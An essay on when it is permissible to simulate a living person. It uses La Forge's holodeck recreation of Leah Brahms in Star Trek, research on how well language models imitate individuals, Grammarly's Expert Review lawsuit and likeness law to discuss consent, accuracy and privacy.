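If the simulation has a mind, its willingness to kiss La Forge matters, but only for itself. It can't consent for Brahms to the use of her face, any more than a twin could. Even its own consent is doubtful. It disagrees with La Forge and offers him a massage unasked, which suggests some independence, but he ordered its personality, it can't leave the holodeck, and he can switch it off at any time. He then left it off for a year. Bennett says he should have deleted the program for Brahms's sake, but if the simulation has a mind, that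 would have killed it.

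## When may a living expert be simulated to get work done?

In the comments below DeCandido's *Star Trek* review, Bennett also defends the simulated Leah on practical grounds. He calls it an "expert program" that reproduces a particular person's knowledge and way of thinking, as the next best thing to asking them. He says the idea comes from AI research and science fiction, and that people have suggested using it to preserve great thinkers' knowledge after they die. La Forge had to save the ship, and the person who knew its engines best wasn't aboard. According to Bennett, La Forge had the computer add Brahms's personality so he could talk through ideas with someone.

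AI researchers have a similar but usually narrower term, the expert system. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed specialists and turned what they said into rules that a computer could apply. Unlike Brahms, these specialists took part, and the programs didn't look or talk like them.

### Five conditions

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm would call the simulated Leah a digital duplicate, a partial digital recreation of a real person that can do at least some things without a human controlling it. Some duplicates copy how a person thinks, and others copy how the person looks and sounds. La Forge's simulation does both. The violinist on his date isn't a duplicate of anyone.

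Danaher and Nyholm propose a "minimally viable permissibility principle", which they hope people with very different moral views could accept. Under it, making and using a duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. **Informed consent.** The person knows who is copying them and why, can try out the duplicate before others use it, and can withdraw consent at any time. A new use needs new consent.
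2. **Some positive value.** The duplicate does somebody some good, even if it only amuses them. A fraudster's profit doesn't count.
3. **Transparency.** Anyone who deals with the duplicate knows that it is one.
4. **Risk mitigation.** Whoever controls the duplicate takes reasonable steps to prevent harm, such as someone stealing it or using it for impersonation.
5. **No need for the real person.** A man who sends a duplicate to chat with his wife every evening fails this condition, because what matters to her is that he is the one listening.

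The simulated Leah does better on these conditions during the emergency than it does a year later.

| Condition | In the asteroid trap | When Brahms comes aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Missing, with about three hours to spare | Missing, after a year in which La Forge could have asked |
| Value | High: it helps with the shields and with testing ways out | Low: the program is mostly a keepsake |
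| Transparency | Met: La Forge knows what he is talking to | Met on paper: nobody mistakes the program for Brahms |
| Risk mitigation | Partly met: he tests its engineering advice but does nothing to protect Brahms | Not met: the file is unprotected, and he sends her to look through the files |
| No need for the real person | Met for engineering advice | Not met: he relies on it to get to know her |

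La Forge meets the transparency condition even though he hides the program from Brahms, because the condition protects people who talk to a duplicate, and she hasn't talked to this one. Hiding the program's existence from her is a failure of consent.

Danaher and Nyholm present their conditions as enough to make a duplicate permissible, but leave open whether some could be relaxed. The missing consent therefore doesn't prove that La Forge did wrong in the trap, only that he needs some other justification.

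They also consider the objection that a consent rule would forbid harmless private uses. On this view, if a man may throw darts at a picture of his boss, he may also make a duplicate of his boss to shout at. They reply that a duplicate is hard to keep private and takes more personal data to make than a picture. Both points apply to La Forge, who drew on Brahms's Starfleet file and then failed to keep the simulation from her.

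### Does the emergency excuse him?

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Most people think the hiker does nothing wrong by breaking in, but still owes the owner for the furniture. A Minnesota court reasoned similarly in a 1910 case about a crew who kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm. It held that the crew had acted sensibly, but that the ship's owner still had to pay for the damage to the dock.

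The same reasoning supports Bennett's defence. Because everyone aboard was likely to die, La Forge could use Brahms's work and likeness without waiting for permission. Even someone who agrees with Kirkpatrick that unauthorised simulation is like trespass could accept this, since the hiker trespasses too.

But necessity excuses only what the emergency requires. The hiker may burn the chairs to survive the storm, but he has no need to read the owner's letters. It is less clear whether La Forge needed Brahms's personality, since the figure had already given him an idea for the shields before it had one. Bennett could reply that La Forge couldn't know what would help next, and that a colleague who argues back is useful when you are tired and frightened. But La Forge could have asked the computer for an argumentative engineer who wasn't based on a real person and had access to the same design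 records. That would have been worse only if Brahms's own judgement added something her papers didn't contain.

La Forge deserves the benefit of the doubt on this, because he had little time to think through the alternatives. But the emergency doesn't excuse the kiss, which happened after Picard had flown the ship clear.

Another commenter below DeCandido's review doesn't understand how La Forge avoided charges once Brahms found the program. He thinks a military-style organisation would have held at least an administrative hearing, and would probably have cleared La Forge because the simulation saved the ship. The simulation deserves less credit than that, since La Forge himself came up with the plan that worked. But a hearing seems sensible, because someone who acts without permission in an emergency should expect to explain himself later.

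### What he owed her afterwards

La Forge first owed Brahms a message explaining that the ship had been in danger, that the computer had simulated her from her work and her file, and that the simulation had helped. She could then have asked to see the program or told him to delete it. The message would have been awkward to write, but much less awkward than her discovering the program herself, as she did.

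La Forge also owed Brahms credit for the designs and papers he relied on, though it is hard to say what else she deserved credit for. She didn't deserve it for everything the simulated Leah suggested, because she had never heard the suggestions and might have disagreed with them. If Picard had followed the simulation's advice to let the computer fly and lost the ship, the records would have shown a disastrous recommendation under Brahms's name. To report the work honestly, La Forge would have had to say that he worked from her designs with the help of a simulation she had not checked.

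Finally, La Forge should have deleted the program or asked Brahms whether he could keep it. Starfleet might have wanted a record of how the ship escaped, but a transcript would have been enough. La Forge might also have wanted the program for the next emergency, but he had a year to ask Brahms, who might have agreed to a version that talked only about engines.

### How accurate was the simulated Leah?

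Consent doesn't make a simulation accurate. Even if Brahms had agreed to be simulated, the simulation could have misrepresented her badly, and La Forge would still have needed a reason to trust it.

The computer got small things about Brahms right, such as her taste for fungilli. It left out her marriage, though DeCandido points out that La Forge never checked, and it made the simulated Brahms much warmer than the real one is when La Forge meets her.

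That last comparison is a little unfair, because the simulated Leah met La Forge as a partner in a crisis, while Brahms met him as the man who had altered her engines. When Brahms and La Forge face a crisis together, they work about as well as he had hoped. The simulation was a fairly good guide to Brahms as a colleague but a bad guide to how she would treat a stranger. Nothing suggests it had any basis for the romance.

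Researchers have since tested how well language models can imitate particular people who agreed to take part. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched participants' answers 85% as well as they matched their own when asked again two weeks later.

Two studies from 2025 show why a figure like that can mislead. Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked more than 2,000 Americans some 500 questions over several rounds and gave a model most of the answers. The model matched people's answers to the remaining questions about 72% of the time. People repeated their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, so the model seems to come close. Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues then ran 19 new studies comparing people from the same panel with their simulated counterparts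 on 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the model's was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

A model can often predict a person's answers correctly when most people answer alike. The correlation is a harder test because it measures how well the model predicts the ways one person differs from others. The detailed personal data improved those predictions but did little to help the model predict a given person's exact answers. Newer models may do better, but the participants had answered hundreds of questions about themselves, and the holodeck had no interview with Brahms.

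These studies also don't test whether a model can stand in for an expert. An older experiment comes closer. In 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained a version of the language model GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model philosophical questions, then asked 25 experts on his work to pick his real answer from a set of five. The experts were right about half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. So the model could write convincingly in Dennett's style, but that doesn't show that he would have agreed with what it wrote. Dennett gave permission for the model to be trained on his work, although he wanted to outlaw what he called "counterfeit people".

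La Forge tested the simulated Leah's engineering by running trials, but he had no such check on its personality, and the personality misled him. The computer could probably have simulated Brahms more accurately using her personal logs, but it had rightly refused to open them. Making a simulation of someone more accurate will often mean intruding further on their privacy.

### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

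In August 2025, the widely used writing app Grammarly began simulating living experts for everyday work, with no emergency to excuse it. The complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), a lawsuit against Grammarly's owner, describes how the feature, called Expert Review, worked. A paying customer uploaded some writing, and the software picked relevant experts and announced that it was "Applying ideas from" them. It then put short comments next to the text, each with an expert's name. One comment under the name of the investigative journalist Julia Angwin advised the writer to "Lead with personal stake". The customer could click for a longer suggestion and insert sample wording.

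The experts included the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Angwin says that the company never asked her and that she learned about the feature from another journalist's article. She sued on 11 March 2026, seeking to represent hundreds of others.

Superhuman, which owns Grammarly, had announced earlier that day that it was switching the feature off. In Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised and said that few people had used the feature. He had already acknowledged "valid critical feedback" from experts who felt it misrepresented their voices. But he said that the legal claims had no merit and that the company would fight them.

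Expert Review was a much thinner imitation than the simulated Leah, with no face, voice or conversation. It is nevertheless harder to defend, because the company was selling a subscription and had plenty of time to ask the experts. The feature probably had some value, since even Angwin's complaint says customers got helpful feedback. Whether it was transparent is disputed. The company described the suggestions as inspired by the experts' work and did not claim that the experts had taken part. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that this defence was "just garbage", because the names were there to make the AI's advice more credible.

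Kaag has a stake in the comparison because he made his own chatbot for the company Rebind. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts about Henry David Thoreau's *Walden*, and the chatbot uses his commentary word for word. Still, his example shows that a company can ask experts before simulating them. Using his recorded words also reduces the problem of accuracy, because the software doesn't have to predict what he would say.

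Angwin's complaint raises that problem. The software used her published work to infer what advice she would give, and she might disagree with the result. A student who followed the advice and got a bad grade might blame her. Brahms ran a similar risk whenever the simulated Leah recommended a plan.

### What the law covers

Most laws about likeness deal with publishing it or making money from it. La Forge did neither, so they would hardly touch him.

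The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The simulated Leah gave La Forge a massage and a kiss, which don't meet the law's definition of intimate images, and he didn't publish the simulation.

Angwin is relying on older state laws. New York's covers using a living person's name, likeness or voice "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade", and California's covers advertising and selling. LegalReader quotes her as saying that at least 25 states have laws like these. Such laws may well apply to AI imitations. The law firm Skadden reports in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) that a court let New York claims go ahead against Lovo, a company accused of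 cloning people's voices. The same court held that copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the voice itself. None of this would help Brahms much, because La Forge wasn't using her name or likeness for advertising or trade.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a national right to one's own voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). A few senators had free speech concerns, which they expected to settle before the full Senate voted (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*). In July the bill was on its way to the full Senate (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). The 2025 version targeted people who make a replica available to the public and products designed to create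 one. Denmark's government also proposed a right to one's likeness in 2025, which concerned imitations shared with the public. A program that La Forge kept to himself would fall outside both the 2025 bill and the Danish proposal.

European data protection law comes closer, because it covers how an organisation uses personal information even if nobody publishes the result. An organisation needs a legal basis for using someone's data, and generally can't collect it for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. The law exempts purely personal activities, but La Forge would struggle to claim that exemption after using his employer's files on his employer's computer. Protecting someone's life is one legal basis, and it could plausibly cover the hours in the asteroid trap, but not the year he kept the program afterwards.
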